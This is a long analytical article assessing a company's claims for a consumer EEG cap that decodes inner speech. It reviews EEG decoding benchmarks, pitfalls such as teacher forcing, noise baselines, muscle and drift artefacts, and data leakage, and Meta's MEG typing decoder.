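Making the models bigger did not reliably help. REVE-base, for instance, outperformed the larger REVE model. *NeuralBench* (2026), which covers 36 EEG tasks, also ranks foundation models highest, but CTNet did well too, with no pretraining and only 150,000 parameters, compared with 69 million for the leading foundation model. In *EEG-Bench*, Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues (2025) found that simpler models often did about as well on medical diagnosis, particularly when the test data differed from the training data. A cap worn outdoors will often record under conditions that its model's training data didn't include.

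Frozen models do much worse than fine-tuned ones. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026) found that most foundation models needed full fine-tuning for each task. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) reached a similar result on 58 tasks and found that responses to naturalistic stimuli were among the hardest signals to decode. Pretraining on EEG has so far produced better starting points for fine-tuning, but not one model that works for everyone without it.

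### More hours or more people

A company with a fixed budget can record a few people for a long time or many people briefly. Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*. They combined eight public datasets containing a total of 498 hours of EEG, MEG or MRI recordings from 84 people looking at pictures. Their decoders predicted a list of numbers describing each picture, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true numbers.

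The score rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 500 hours to 1,000 would help no more than going from one hour to two. The researchers saw no sign of a plateau. EEG needed the most data, about 5,000 viewings to reach a correlation of 0.01, compared with 2,300 for MEG.

More data from the same person helped steadily, but adding more people hardly helped. In the EEG dataset with the most volunteers, doubling the number of volunteers from 24 to 48 raised the correlation by 0.004, which could easily be due to chance. But each volunteer had contributed less than an hour of data, so the experiment can't show what would happen with many people recorded for a long time.

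Kwon and colleagues justified recording only one man for MegNIST by saying that data per person matters more than the total across people. They cite d'Ascoli and colleagues' study of 723 people reading or listening, which supports the claim only weakly. Across the study's nine datasets, accuracy showed a weak upward trend with hours per person and no consistent relationship with total hours. But the datasets also differed in language, task and equipment, any of which could have produced that trend. Accuracy also rose when d'Ascoli's team added people to the training data, roughly with the logarithm of the number of people.

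*LibriBrain* (2025), which presents over 50 hours of MEG from one person, makes the same point about depth. It is not independent support, though, because it cites what appears to be an earlier version of the same study. Banville and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because they varied the number of people within a dataset.

However, the people tested in both studies had also supplied training data, while a cap for sale has to work for people who haven't. d'Ascoli and colleagues warn that recording only a few people in depth may make it harder to build a model that works for new ones, and their decoder needs some fine-tuning for each new person.

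Decoding words from someone new is still unsolved, even with magnetic recordings. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026) sets this as a challenge, with about 40 minutes of data from each of 12 people, 20 minutes from each of 10 others, 10 minutes from each of another 10, and none from the last 8.

### Fifteen minutes of calibration for pictures

The most encouraging result for a shared EEG model comes from Alljoined's *ENIGMA* (Kneeland, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that redraws the picture a person is looking at. A shared network condenses one second of EEG into 184 numbers. A small layer of about 34,000 weights, different for each person, converts these numbers into a common format. Another shared stage turns the result into a 1,024-number description of a picture, and an image generator draws the picture from that description.

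The team pretrained ENIGMA on other people's data and then adapted it to one volunteer, whose results were in the middle of a group of ten. With 15 minutes of the volunteer's data, or about 4,000 viewings, it did better than an older system trained on all of that person's recordings. Without pretraining, ENIGMA produced nothing recognisable from the same 15 minutes.

Pretraining helped ENIGMA most when the new user had little data, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. This is probably because ENIGMA had learned from people doing the same task with known pictures, while a general foundation model learns from unlabelled EEG of many kinds. Sabi's new users might also need to provide less data if its volunteers had spent many hours thinking known words.

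The tests were easier for the decoder than everyday use would be. Each volunteer saw every test picture 80 times, and the researchers averaged the responses, which cuts random noise about ninefold. Having to think each word 80 times would make the cap impractical. Even with averaging, a version of ENIGMA trained on everyone's full data picked the right picture out of 200 in only 22.6% of cases with laboratory equipment costing about $60,000, and in 6.0% with a $2,200 headset. Guessing would give 0.5%.

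Adding more people, up to 30, also didn't raise the accuracy ENIGMA reached with all of a person's data. It only shortened calibration. If the same held for inner speech, a shared model would only help new users reach sooner the accuracy they could have reached with hours of their own recordings. Csaky recorded himself for about nine hours, and his accuracy was barely above chance. Chen and colleagues did find lasting gains from pretraining, so ENIGMA's limit may not apply to every model.

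Like Alljoined, *NEED* reports progress with new people, describing a system that reconstructs pictures and video from their EEG without calibration.

But pictures are a much easier target than inner speech. The experimenter knows exactly what appeared on the screen and when. Every volunteer can look at the same pictures, so the model can match one brain's responses to another's. The response is also strong and follows the picture at a fairly constant delay. ENIGMA's 4,000 viewings took 15 minutes, or one every 0.23 seconds. Someone thinking one word per second would produce 900 examples in that time, and nobody could say exactly when each word began.

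### What Sabi's 100,000 hours could contain

Sabi's reported total averages 1,000 hours per volunteer, or 25 working weeks. Sabi could have finished in about six months with 100 caps in use at once, but would have needed almost five years with ten.

Banville and colleagues estimate that commercial recording services charge about $263 for an hour of EEG. At that price, Sabi's collection would have cost $26 million, more than half of what the company raised in October. Sabi presumably found a cheaper way, such as having people wear a cap while they worked. The collection could also include hours when volunteers rested or slept. Such recordings can help with pretraining, but they aren't paired with known words.

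If the figure is right, Sabi has far more data per person than any language-decoding study described here. Marquardt and colleagues roughly doubled their decoder's gain over chance by using ten times as much data from one reader. If each further tenfold increase added the same amount, going from their 49 hours to 1,000 would multiply the gain by about 1.65. In their main test, the decoder would then include the correct word in a list of ten candidates for 11 more words in every 100 than chance would, up from seven. That would be a clear scientific improvement, but it is still a long way from producing text, and it applies to reading rather than inner speech.

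What the volunteers did during those hours also matters. The recordings are reportedly labeled, but Sabi has not published what the labels are. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Activity | Source of the label | Weakness for inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or listening | The text or audio | The brain is responding to words from outside |
| Typing | The keyboard | The signal may come from planned finger movements |
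| Speaking aloud | A microphone | Face and jaw muscles add strong signals |
| Thinking a word on instruction | The instruction | Nobody can check that the person thought it |
| Thinking freely and reporting it afterwards | The person's report | The timing is vague |
| Working or resting | None | Useful for pretraining only |

In October, Sabi announced a model that helps predict keystrokes, which suggests that some volunteers typed. Typing is convenient because it leaves a record of every letter, as in Meta's Brain2Qwerty study, where Dolan reports that volunteers typed memorised sentences. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that only perceiving language and producing it outwardly yield large amounts of well-timed data.

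Instructions are the closest substitute for inner speech, but researchers have to trust that the volunteer follows them. Kwon and colleagues checked their one volunteer by placing an electrode over his jaw for three runs, filming him in the last session, and having him press a button whenever the word "button" appeared in place of a digit. He pressed it every time. These checks show that he was paying attention and kept his mouth still, but not that he thought "seven" rather than "six". If a volunteer's mind wanders on three trials in ten, three labels in ten are false, and the researchers can't tell which.

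At one word every two seconds, each volunteer would produce 1.8 million thought words in 1,000 hours, compared with about 13,000 from Csaky. Sabi may have found 100 people willing to do this, but it is hard to imagine them concentrating on such a task for 125 days each. More likely, inner speech makes up a small part of the collection, and the model learns most of what it needs about language from recordings of people reading, speaking or typing.

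### Whether old recordings suit a new cap

Sabi already had its recordings in April but was still completing its custom chip in October, so most of the 100,000 hours must have come from other sensors or from early versions of its own. *Today's signal*, from the newsletter Analytics Drift, describes this as deliberate, saying that Sabi collected the data and trained the model first, then designed sensors to suit the model.

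That order has advantages, since the model can show which signals are worth recording. But a model trained on one kind of cap has learned that cap's sensor positions, noise and faults. Sabi could average groups of its new sensors to imitate the old electrodes and give the model a familiar kind of signal. Averaging would discard any fine detail that only the dense cap can record. The model can't learn to use such detail from the old recordings, because they don't contain it.

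Current models still work to some extent when the electrode layout changes. Chen and colleagues found that models that accept any arrangement of electrodes usually scored higher than those that require a fixed set. Two older foundation models did poorly in *NeuralBench*, possibly in part because they needed an extra layer to convert each new layout into the one they had learned.

A change in signal quality is harder to correct. To train ENIGMA on both the laboratory equipment and the cheaper headset, Kneeland and colleagues kept only the 32 electrode positions the two devices shared. The number of electrodes explained little of the gap in accuracy between the devices. Accuracy also rose more slowly with additional data from the cheaper headset than with additional data from the laboratory equipment, so Sabi would need even more recordings if its cap were noisier than its earlier equipment.

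The headset in that comparison used gel, but Sabi's cap is meant to work without it. Sabi will probably need new labelled recordings from the cap itself. Ten hours from each of 100 people would be only 1% of its original collection, but Sabi can't make those recordings with the final hardware until it finishes the chip.

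## How a decoder can seem to read thoughts without doing so

Some published EEG decoders have scored as well on random noise as on brain recordings, and one could identify the kind of picture paired with each recording even when the recordings came from a watermelon. These decoders relied on information other than brain activity, such as common patterns in English or the time of the recording. Sabi has not published a test of its cap or of BrainLLM, so outsiders cannot check whether its results have the same flaws.

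### Sentences from random noise

Much of the research on turning EEG into whole sentences uses ZuCo, a pair of public datasets of EEG from 30 people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. A neural network converts the EEG for each word into a list of numbers, and a language model uses these to write the text one word at a time.

Most teams have tested such systems with teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. Suppose the true sentence is "I will be ten minutes late" and the model writes "tin" as its fourth word. The test replaces "tin" with "ten" before the model predicts the fifth word. By the last word, the model has been given "I will be ten minutes", and a good language model can often predict "late" from that without any EEG. These corrections are impossible when someone is typing by thought, because the computer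 has no copy of the intended sentence.

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues trained and tested three language models on ZuCo, then repeated both steps with random numbers in place of the EEG. The table shows the models' BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the true sentence.

| Language model | EEG, with teacher forcing | Noise, with teacher forcing | EEG, without | Noise, without |
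|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 39.3 | 39.7 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus | 38.2 | 39.2 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Teacher forcing raised the scores roughly threefold or more, while real EEG outscored noise in only one comparison, by 1.1 points. With teacher forcing, BART produced exactly the same words for one lukewarm film review whether its input was EEG or noise. Without it, BART's output for that review was a sentence about a man elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946.

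The same group later published the peer-reviewed critique in *Scientific Reports* that Wilkins cites in his article on Sabi. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists the group's advice to other researchers, which is to let the model write without help, compare it with a version given noise instead of EEG, and claim that it has learned from EEG only if it clearly beats that version.

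*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with eight models, including an EEG foundation model, and again found no statistically detectable difference between EEG and noise on ZuCo. This shows that none of these systems had learned to use information about language in the recordings, though the recordings may still contain some.

### Fluent text from a weak signal

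A language model can write a plausible sentence even when the brain signal gives it almost no information. It relies on its language-model prior, which is what it can guess from the regularities of language alone. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GLIM, a system from 2025, writes fluent sentences when its input is noise, even though it works without teacher forcing.

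SemKey, a system built by Wang and colleagues, first uses the EEG to estimate a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability. A language model then writes a sentence from these estimates and the EEG. SemKey produces gibberish when given noise, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that it depends on the brain signal.

With real EEG, SemKey produces fluent sentences that are mostly wrong. One sentence in the test was about Aldous Huxley, a British writer who emigrated to the United States. SemKey's version was about a "Nicola Carvinsky", an American politician, actress, producer and writer with different dates of birth and death. It was right only in being a short biography of a writer. Over the whole test, SemKey recovered 2.7% of the nouns, verbs and adjectives, compared with 2.0% for an older model that printed the same sentence for every recording.

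SemKey's score for topic looks much better, at 83.5% correct. Wang and colleagues give chance level as 50% because there are two topics, biographies and film reviews, but that is the right baseline only if both are equally common. In the four parts of ZuCo that Jo and colleagues counted, about three-quarters of the readings were of Wikipedia sentences. If SemKey's test had the same mix, a program that always answered "biography" would score about 75%.

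SemKey also receives a label for the person and the dataset behind each recording. The film reviews come from the older of the two ZuCo datasets, so "biography" is the correct topic for every recording in the newer one.

Topic alone could explain much of another result. SemKey's output was closer in meaning to the true sentence than to a randomly chosen one 72.3% of the time. A system that identified only the topic could reach about 69% with the same three-to-one mix. With 24 candidate sentences, SemKey picked the right one 16.2% of the time. Topic alone would give about 8%, so SemKey evidently also used something else. That could be the meaning of the words or just the length of the sentence, since longer sentences take longer to read.

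Testing a finished system on noise can't separate these explanations, because noise removes every clue at once. A more informative test swaps real recordings, giving the system EEG from the same person reading a different sentence. Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *BrainLLM*, which describes a system unrelated to Sabi's program of the same name. Their system continues a text with the help of fMRI, a scan that tracks blood oxygen in the brain. In the dataset with the most data per person, it scored 19.0 on BLEU-1 with the right scans and 16.7 with swapped ones.

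The language model and the preceding text could account for most of the score, but the scans also contributed. In a blind comparison, human judges preferred the text from the correct scans 48.4% of the time and the text from swapped scans 39.2% of the time, and otherwise couldn't decide. *Brain-to-text*, a study of implants, used a similar control. The researchers shifted the training recordings by half their length while leaving the words in place, so the signals still looked like brain activity but no longer matched the text.

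### Muscles and eyes

People may tense their jaw or face slightly when they imagine speaking. If the tension differs between two words, a decoder can use the muscles' signals alone to tell the words apart.

*Unpacking the Success of Riemannian Tangent Space Decoding for Speech Imagery*, by Tates, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues, looked for such clues in the data behind Nguyen and colleagues' high scores. Its decoder distinguished an imagined "in" from an imagined "cooperate" about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it did little better than chance at telling "in" from "out", one long word from another, or one vowel from another. A decoder that recognised the words themselves should have distinguished some of these pairs too.

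"Cooperate" takes longer to imagine than "in", which leaves more time for muscles to tense. For one of the two people with the best results, the decoder relied most on sensors at the right edge of the cap, where fast activity was stronger for "cooperate". Tates and colleagues attribute this to muscle tension. For the other person, the decoder relied on sensors towards the back of the head. The written word had stayed on the screen throughout, so the decoder may have picked up a response to seeing it. One sensor and one frequency band were enough for 61% accuracy for this person.

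Muscle signals probably don't fully explain the decoder's accuracy. When Tates and colleagues removed all activity above 40 cycles a second, where muscle signals are usually most obvious, accuracy stayed at about 74%. But muscles also produce some activity below that frequency.

Eye movements cause a similar problem. The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so each movement changes the voltage at nearby sensors, often by much more than the brain does. Readers also look longer at long or unfamiliar words, so their eye movements vary with the text. *Brain-CLIPLM*, which picks sentences from a fixed pool, divides the EEG into words based on when the reader looked at each one. Someone who is only thinking a sentence has no words to look at, and the system has not yet been tested on inner speech.

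To check for both problems, researchers can record from the jaw, the neck and around the eyes during the EEG, then train the same decoder on those recordings alone. If it does about as well as it does with the cap, the cap's score is not evidence that the decoder is reading brain activity.

### Decoding the time of the recording

If a volunteer thinks one word 20 times in a row and then moves on to the next, a decoder can identify the word from slow drift in the EEG, which indicates when each recording was made.

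A laboratory in Karlsruhe found this problem in its own early work on imagined words. Porbadnigk, Wester and colleagues describe a new experiment in *EEG-Based Speech Recognition*, in which 21 people took part in sessions where they imagined "alpha", "bravo", "charlie", "delta" and "echo" 20 times each. The decoder was right 45.5% of the time when each word had its own block, but only 19.5% of the time when the words came in random order, where chance was 20%. In the block sessions, it also confused words from neighbouring blocks more often than words from distant ones.

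The volunteers said they concentrated better when the words came in blocks, which might have made their signals clearer. But blocks of five repetitions should have kept some of that advantage, and accuracy with them was only 22.1%.

In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a decoder on recordings that contained no brain activity. They put 64 electrodes on each of ten watermelons, recorded for over an hour, and labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had looked at 40 kinds of picture, one kind per block. A simple neural network identified the right label 88.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. An earlier study of people with the same block design had reported 82.9%.

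Xu's team also labelled the watermelon recordings as if they came from an emotion experiment. The network scored 89% when training and test data could come from the same block, and 25%, chance level, when they had to come from different blocks.

Researchers still disagree about how much drift inflates results in people. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends block designs because people respond most consistently in them, and estimates the inflation in its own experiment at less than 10%. The watermelon recordings show that drift alone can produce a very high score, but not how much it contributed to the results of any particular human study. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) reports accuracy modestly above chance even with pictures in random order, so drift can't explain every success.

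When people imagine words, the similarity between two of their EEG recordings seems to depend much more on when the recordings were made than on what the person was thinking. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of recordings from the same person. Similarity was about 18% for recordings from different days and 21.6% for recordings made close together. Thinking the same sentence both times added only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

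Drift may also explain how the winner of the 2020 competition scored 82.6% on five imagined words. Tates and colleagues trained their own decoder on two phrases from the competition data, "hello" and "thank you", and it told them apart 73% of the time. It still scored 71% on the half-second after the imagining had stopped. A thought may linger that long, and the team did not test the winning decoder. The competition data no longer include the original order of the trials, so nobody can separate the blocks to check for drift. With Nguyen and colleagues' data, by contrast, accuracy fell to 55% once the imagining stopped, as one would expect if the decoder relied on something people did during the task.

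Decoders that seem to recognise words are still sometimes detecting when each word was recorded. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a decoder for handwritten letters that often confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as "f" and "g". If the volunteers wrote the letters in alphabetical order, the decoder may have confused these letters because they were recorded close together in time. Random order is the best protection. When words have to come in blocks, researchers can test the decoder on blocks that were not used to train it, provided that each word occurs in several blocks.

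### Familiar sentences and familiar people

A decoder that has seen a sentence in training only has to recognise it, which is much easier than working out a new one. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset for testing models without teacher forcing, but its sentences repeat, so a model can be tested on ones it saw in training. They chose two of seven volunteers for their good concentration. Over eight days, each read sentences one word at a time and then silently recalled them. Each sentence appeared four times in the first half of the experiment, and each sentence in a smaller set appeared 16 times in the second half.

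The decoder converted the EEG into numbers representing the sentence's meaning. The best model's numbers correlated at 0.17 with the true ones, compared with 0.07 when the model got noise. This is better evidence than the ZuCo scores, because the training and test recordings came from different sessions. But the test sentences also occurred in the training data, and adding other sentences to the training data did not help. Zhang and colleagues say that training and test sentences need to cover the same topics. The decoder may also have just learned to recognise individual sentences.

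When the researchers compared the words of the output with the true text, the same model scored 16.2 on BLEU-1 with EEG and 16.0 with noise. They estimate that the decoder would need about 700 repetitions of each sentence to match its meaning as closely as machine translation does, which would be impractical for most messages.

Testing a decoder on the same people it was trained on can also inflate its scores. Suva and colleagues note that the accuracy of Abdalla and colleagues' decoder on four words dropped from 96 to 99% to between 50 and 53% when it was tested on someone new. Some drop is normal, but Suva and colleagues suspect that information from the test recordings leaked into training, which could have happened if all the recordings were normalised together before some were set aside for testing.

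Leaks can also come from cutting up the data. Nguyen and colleagues divided each trial into three pieces of 1.4 seconds, each starting 0.1 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring pieces overlapped by 93%. When Tates and colleagues let pieces of the same trial fall into both training and test data, their decoder scored 89%, compared with 74% when they kept each trial together.

### The Birbaumer case

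In 2017 Niels Birbaumer of the University of Tübingen and his colleagues reported that four people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, had answered yes-or-no questions through a brain-computer interface. The answers came from blood oxygen levels, measured through the skull with near-infrared light. The case is therefore not evidence about EEG, although some accounts describe an electrode cap.

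Germany's main research funder, the DFG, investigated and found the data incomplete and the results flawed. The journal retracted the paper, and the university dismissed Birbaumer. He disputed the findings, and several scientists publicly supported him. He and the DFG settled their legal dispute in 2022.

A faulty decoder is especially harmful to patients like these because they can't correct its mistakes by typing or speaking. If the computer wrongly prints "yes" to a question about her treatment, a patient who can't move has no other way to object.

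### A fair test of BrainLLM

Sabi's launch text for BrainLLM gives no accuracy figure or test protocol. A figure would mean little unless readers also knew how common each answer was.

In a made-up example, two programs try to answer the question "Was this person indoors or outdoors?" for 100 recordings, 70 from indoor scenes and 30 from outdoor scenes. The table compares the two programs, one that ignores the EEG and one that uses it.

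| Imaginary program | Indoor scenes correct | Outdoor scenes correct | Total correct | Expected total with shuffled recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "indoors" | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Uses the EEG | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 53% |

Both programs get 70% of the answers right, so the total doesn't show whether a program has used the brain signal. Researchers can find out by checking the results for each kind of scene, or by shuffling the recordings and seeing whether accuracy drops.

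For a fair test, Sabi would have to fix the software and the questions in advance, and someone outside the company would have to keep the true answers hidden. BrainLLM would then answer each question three times, once with the right recording, once with another person's, and once with no brain signal. The version without a signal should still get the question and any other context, such as the time of day, because "lunch" is a good guess at what someone is thinking about at noon.

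If one of the six volunteers spent most of the time outdoors, BrainLLM could do well just by recognising that person's EEG. Swapping recordings between people wouldn't reveal this, so the testers should also swap recordings from the same person and session. Movement could also reveal the setting, because walking outside shakes the sensors more than sitting at a desk. To avoid this, volunteers could sit in the same chair and imagine the scenes in random order.

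Answers about concepts need to be scored differently, because a word like "travel" fits many thoughts. Judges could use BrainLLM's answer to try to pick the matching thought from ten descriptions. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. If "travel" fitted four of the ten, judges would pick the right one only 25% of the time, so vague answers would score low. The test should also include people whose EEG was not used to train BrainLLM.

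### A fair test of the cap

To test the cap, an outside laboratory could write several hundred short sentences that Sabi has not seen and give them to wearers on cards in random order. Each wearer would read a card, put it away, wait a few seconds for the brain's response to reading to fade, and think the sentence once. The wearers should not have contributed to Sabi's training data, apart from whatever calibration the company will ask of its customers, and none of the test sentences should appear in that calibration.

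Testers would have to disconnect any cameras and microphones in the cap, or keep their data from the decoder. They would also record muscle activity at the jaw and throat. They would then run the same software on swapped recordings from the same wearer and on a blank signal, and train a second decoder on the muscle recordings.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the cap's word error rate is 60% with the right EEG and 62% with swapped EEG. The language model would be producing nearly all of the text. If the rates were 20% and 95%, the text would clearly depend on the recording. But if the muscle sensors alone also reached 20%, the cap might be decoding facial muscle activity instead of brain activity.

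In some randomly chosen trials, the wearer should do mental arithmetic instead of thinking the sentence on the card. The cap should then type nothing, because Sabi has promised to transcribe only deliberate language. Testers can measure how often the cap invents text by counting the trials in which it types a fluent message anyway.

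## What implants, magnetic scanners and mouthed speech achieve

Systems with better signals than EEG can already turn brain activity into sentences. The best implants get more than 95% of words right, but they require brain surgery. Meta's magnetic system gets an average of 61% right, and its volunteers have to type on a real keyboard inside a scanner. When Meta's researchers tried typing with an ordinary EEG cap, most of the output was wrong. Tacit's headphones need neither surgery nor a scanner, but wearers have to move at least their tongues, and the company has published no accuracy figure.

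### Typing in a magnetic scanner

Meta's Brain2Qwerty reconstructs what people type from recordings of their brain activity. Levy, Zhang and colleagues tested the first version on 35 volunteers in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (2026). The average character error rate was 29% with MEG (individual results ranged from 18% to 47%) and 65% with EEG.

The volunteers were healthy Spanish speakers who could type without seeing their hands. They read a sentence of five to eight words, one word at a time, waited 1.5 seconds and typed it from memory. While typing, they saw no letters on the screen, only a small square that turned slightly with each keystroke. Dolan explains that the square was meant to keep their gaze fixed, so that eye movements from reading couldn't contaminate the recording.

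Participants in the Brain2Qwerty study typed 152 characters a minute, almost exactly the 30 words a minute that Sabi is aiming for. But that was their typing speed, and Brain2Qwerty produced its text only after they had finished the sentence.

The decoder works in four steps, which Lévy, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), an earlier version of the paper:

1. Software cuts out half a second of signal around each keystroke, from 200 milliseconds before it to 300 milliseconds after. With 306 sensors and 50 readings a second, that is about 7,650 numbers per keystroke.
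2. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns across sensors and over time, condenses them into 2,048 numbers. One of its layers has separate weights for each person.
3. A transformer, a network that uses the rest of the sentence as context, adjusts the guess for each keystroke and gives a probability for each of 29 possible characters.
4. A language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia scores each possible character by how well it follows the ones before it. The software keeps the 30 best sequences as it goes along and outputs the winner.

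The last step ranks each candidate character c by

log P(c) + 5 L(c),

where P(c) is the transformer's probability and L(c) is the language model's score. The team chose the weight of 5 by testing different values.

One volunteer typed "LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS" ("the theories reduce the numbers"). The convolutional network alone produced "LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS". Adding the transformer gave "LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS", and the language model corrected the remaining errors. The team had kept similar sentences together when dividing the data, so the decoder could not have copied this one from its training set.

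### Why Brain2Qwerty reads fingers

The closer two keys are on the keyboard, the more often Brain2Qwerty confuses them. If someone types "ten", a decoder of finger movements is likely to produce "trn", because E and R are next to each other. A decoder of inner speech would be more likely to produce "tin" or "den", which sound similar.

Other results from Lévy and colleagues also suggest that the decoder was following finger movements. When software sorted the network's internal representations of the keys into two groups, it separated the left-hand keys from the right-hand ones. The difference between the hands was easiest to detect 40 milliseconds after a key press, when the finger was already moving. Without the language model, the decoder's error rate was 65% when a typist hit the wrong key and 38% for correct keystrokes. The team scored the decoder against the letter the typist should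 have pressed, so one would expect more errors on wrong keystrokes if it was following the finger.

The volunteers may have repeated the sentence in their heads as they typed, which could account for some of the signal, but inner speech isn't needed to explain these results.

Typing rhythm is another possible shortcut. People type familiar letter pairs faster than rare ones, and the first version of Brain2Qwerty received the exact time of every keystroke. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG with artificial signals that kept the same alignment to the keystrokes. Accuracy, counting rare characters as much as common ones, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%. Chance was 3.45%, so rhythm explains very little of the result.

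### The gap between EEG and MEG

Even the best sentences decoded from EEG made little sense. Brain2Qwerty decoded "LA PRESENCIA DE LOS TIPOS IMPONE LOS RETOS" ("the presence of the types imposes the challenges") as "LA DECLARADA DE LOS CELOS ERAN A LOS ACTOS", a string of real Spanish words that doesn't form a sentence.

Lévy and colleagues also tested a simple classifier on a single instant of the recording. It distinguished left-hand from right-hand key presses with 74% accuracy in MEG and 64% in EEG, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified the exact key 22% of the time in MEG and 16% in EEG. Always choosing the most common character would have scored 14%.

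A better model helped far more with MEG than with EEG. The preprint, whose error rates are slightly higher than the published ones, reports that Brain2Qwerty had error rates of 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. Brain2Qwerty, which has about 400 million parameters, improved on EEGNet, the small standard network, by a factor of 2.25 with MEG and 1.14 with EEG. EEGNet must therefore have done almost equally badly with both, with error rates of about 72% and 76%. The larger model's small gain with EEG fits Suva and colleagues' view that the recordings limit EEG decoders more than the models do.

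The comparison is slightly uneven because only five people took part in both kinds of session, and the EEG cap had 61 sensors, a fifth as many as the scanner. The number of sensors is probably not the main reason for the gap. In tests of the second version, half of the scanner's sensors performed almost as well as all of them, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. But half is still more than twice as many as the cap has, so a denser cap might close some of the gap.

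The volunteers also spent only about an hour each in the experiment. More training data reduced the errors with MEG, and it might do the same with EEG. Sabi reportedly has about 1,000 hours of data per person, so it could do better than 65% on this task. The result is still a discouraging starting point, because finger movements should be easier to detect than words that someone only thinks.

### Ten hours per person

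Zhang, Levy and colleagues collected ten times as much data per person for the second version, released in June 2026 (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). Nine people typed 22,000 sentences in the scanner. The average word error rate was 39%, which Meta reports as 61% word accuracy. For the best volunteer, accuracy was 78%, and about half of the decoded sentences had at most one wrong word.

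This time the volunteers heard each sentence before typing it. The decoder no longer needs the timing of their key presses. *Text Without Typing* describes an encoder that turns a continuous stretch of MEG into a string of characters. A second network, the aligner, groups the characters into words using the spaces the encoder has predicted. It is trained to produce a list of numbers for each word that is close to the list the language model Qwen3 uses for the same word. A version of Qwen3 fine-tuned on these recordings then writes the sentence from both the characters and the word numbers.

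The Decoder gives results for three ways of producing text from the same recordings:

| Method | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with the first version's type of language model | 43% | 26% |
| Full second version, with Qwen3 | 39% | 31% |

Qwen3 gets more words right than the older language model, but also more characters wrong. The older model only repairs letters locally, so a badly decoded sentence remains visibly garbled. Qwen3 writes a fluent sentence even when the signal doesn't support one. For "cars are not allowed on this road", it wrote "had she not fallen down the stairs". Someone who received that as a text message could not tell it was a decoding error.

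Meta compares its 61% with the 8% word accuracy of other non-invasive methods. The 8% seems to come from an earlier study that used fMRI, which is much slower than MEG. A fairer comparison is with the older language model, which got 57% of the words right on the same recordings. So most of the progress since the first version must come from the new data and the encoder.

Two results support Sabi's strategy of collecting a lot of data. The encoder's character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings to about 25% with 90 hours, and had not levelled off. Pooling volunteers' data also lowered the word error rate. For the median volunteer, *Text Without Typing* reports 66.5% when the system trained on that person alone and 47.8% when it trained on everyone. This is stronger evidence for a shared model than the picture-decoding studies provide, because adding people hardly helped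 in those studies. But all nine volunteers supplied training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the system would work for someone whose data it hadn't trained on.

Meta describes the second version as capable of real-time decoding, but The Decoder reports that it doesn't yet run live. A more basic problem is that completely paralysed people can't type, as The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out. They would have to imagine or attempt the finger movements, and Meta hasn't yet shown that this works.

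### What Sabi's keystroke model could use

Sabi says it has a model that helps predict a typist's next three to four keystrokes. This is believable, because EEG carries some information about which hand is typing. Dolan describes a 2019 study led by Svetlana Pinet in which scalp electrodes detected the motor areas for the left and right hands switching on and off in sequence as people typed. Pinet also worked on Brain2Qwerty, and a later preprint from the Brain2Qwerty researchers found signs in non-invasive recordings that the brain plans words, syllables and letters before the fingers press the keys.

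Sabi's task is harder than Meta's in one respect. Meta's Brain2Qwerty can use the signal from the movement itself, up to 300 milliseconds after the key press. A model that uses EEG to predict the fourth key from now, about a second ahead, has to detect the plan before the finger moves.

The text already typed is a much richer source. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry log2 27, or 4.75 bits. A good language model that can see the preceding text reduces the uncertainty to roughly one bit, so the text supplies nearly four. By the formula used earlier for word decoders, telling the left hand from the right with 64% accuracy supplies

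1 + 0.64 log2 0.64 + 0.36 log2 0.36 = 0.06 bits.

A more elaborate decoder would extract more information from the EEG, since the 64% comes from a simple classifier using the signal at a single instant. But that instant was after the key press, when the signal was strongest.

A made-up example shows how much such a small amount of information could help. Someone has typed "I will be ten minutes", and a language model gives "late" a 60% chance of coming next, "early" 25% and "away" 15%. A touch typist types "late" with the right hand once and then the left hand three times. For both "earl" and "away", she uses the left hand three times and then the right. If EEG identified the hand for each key with 64% accuracy, and its errors were independent, the best use of it would raise the chance of predicting all four letters from 60% to about 62%. It couldn't help choose between "early" and "away".

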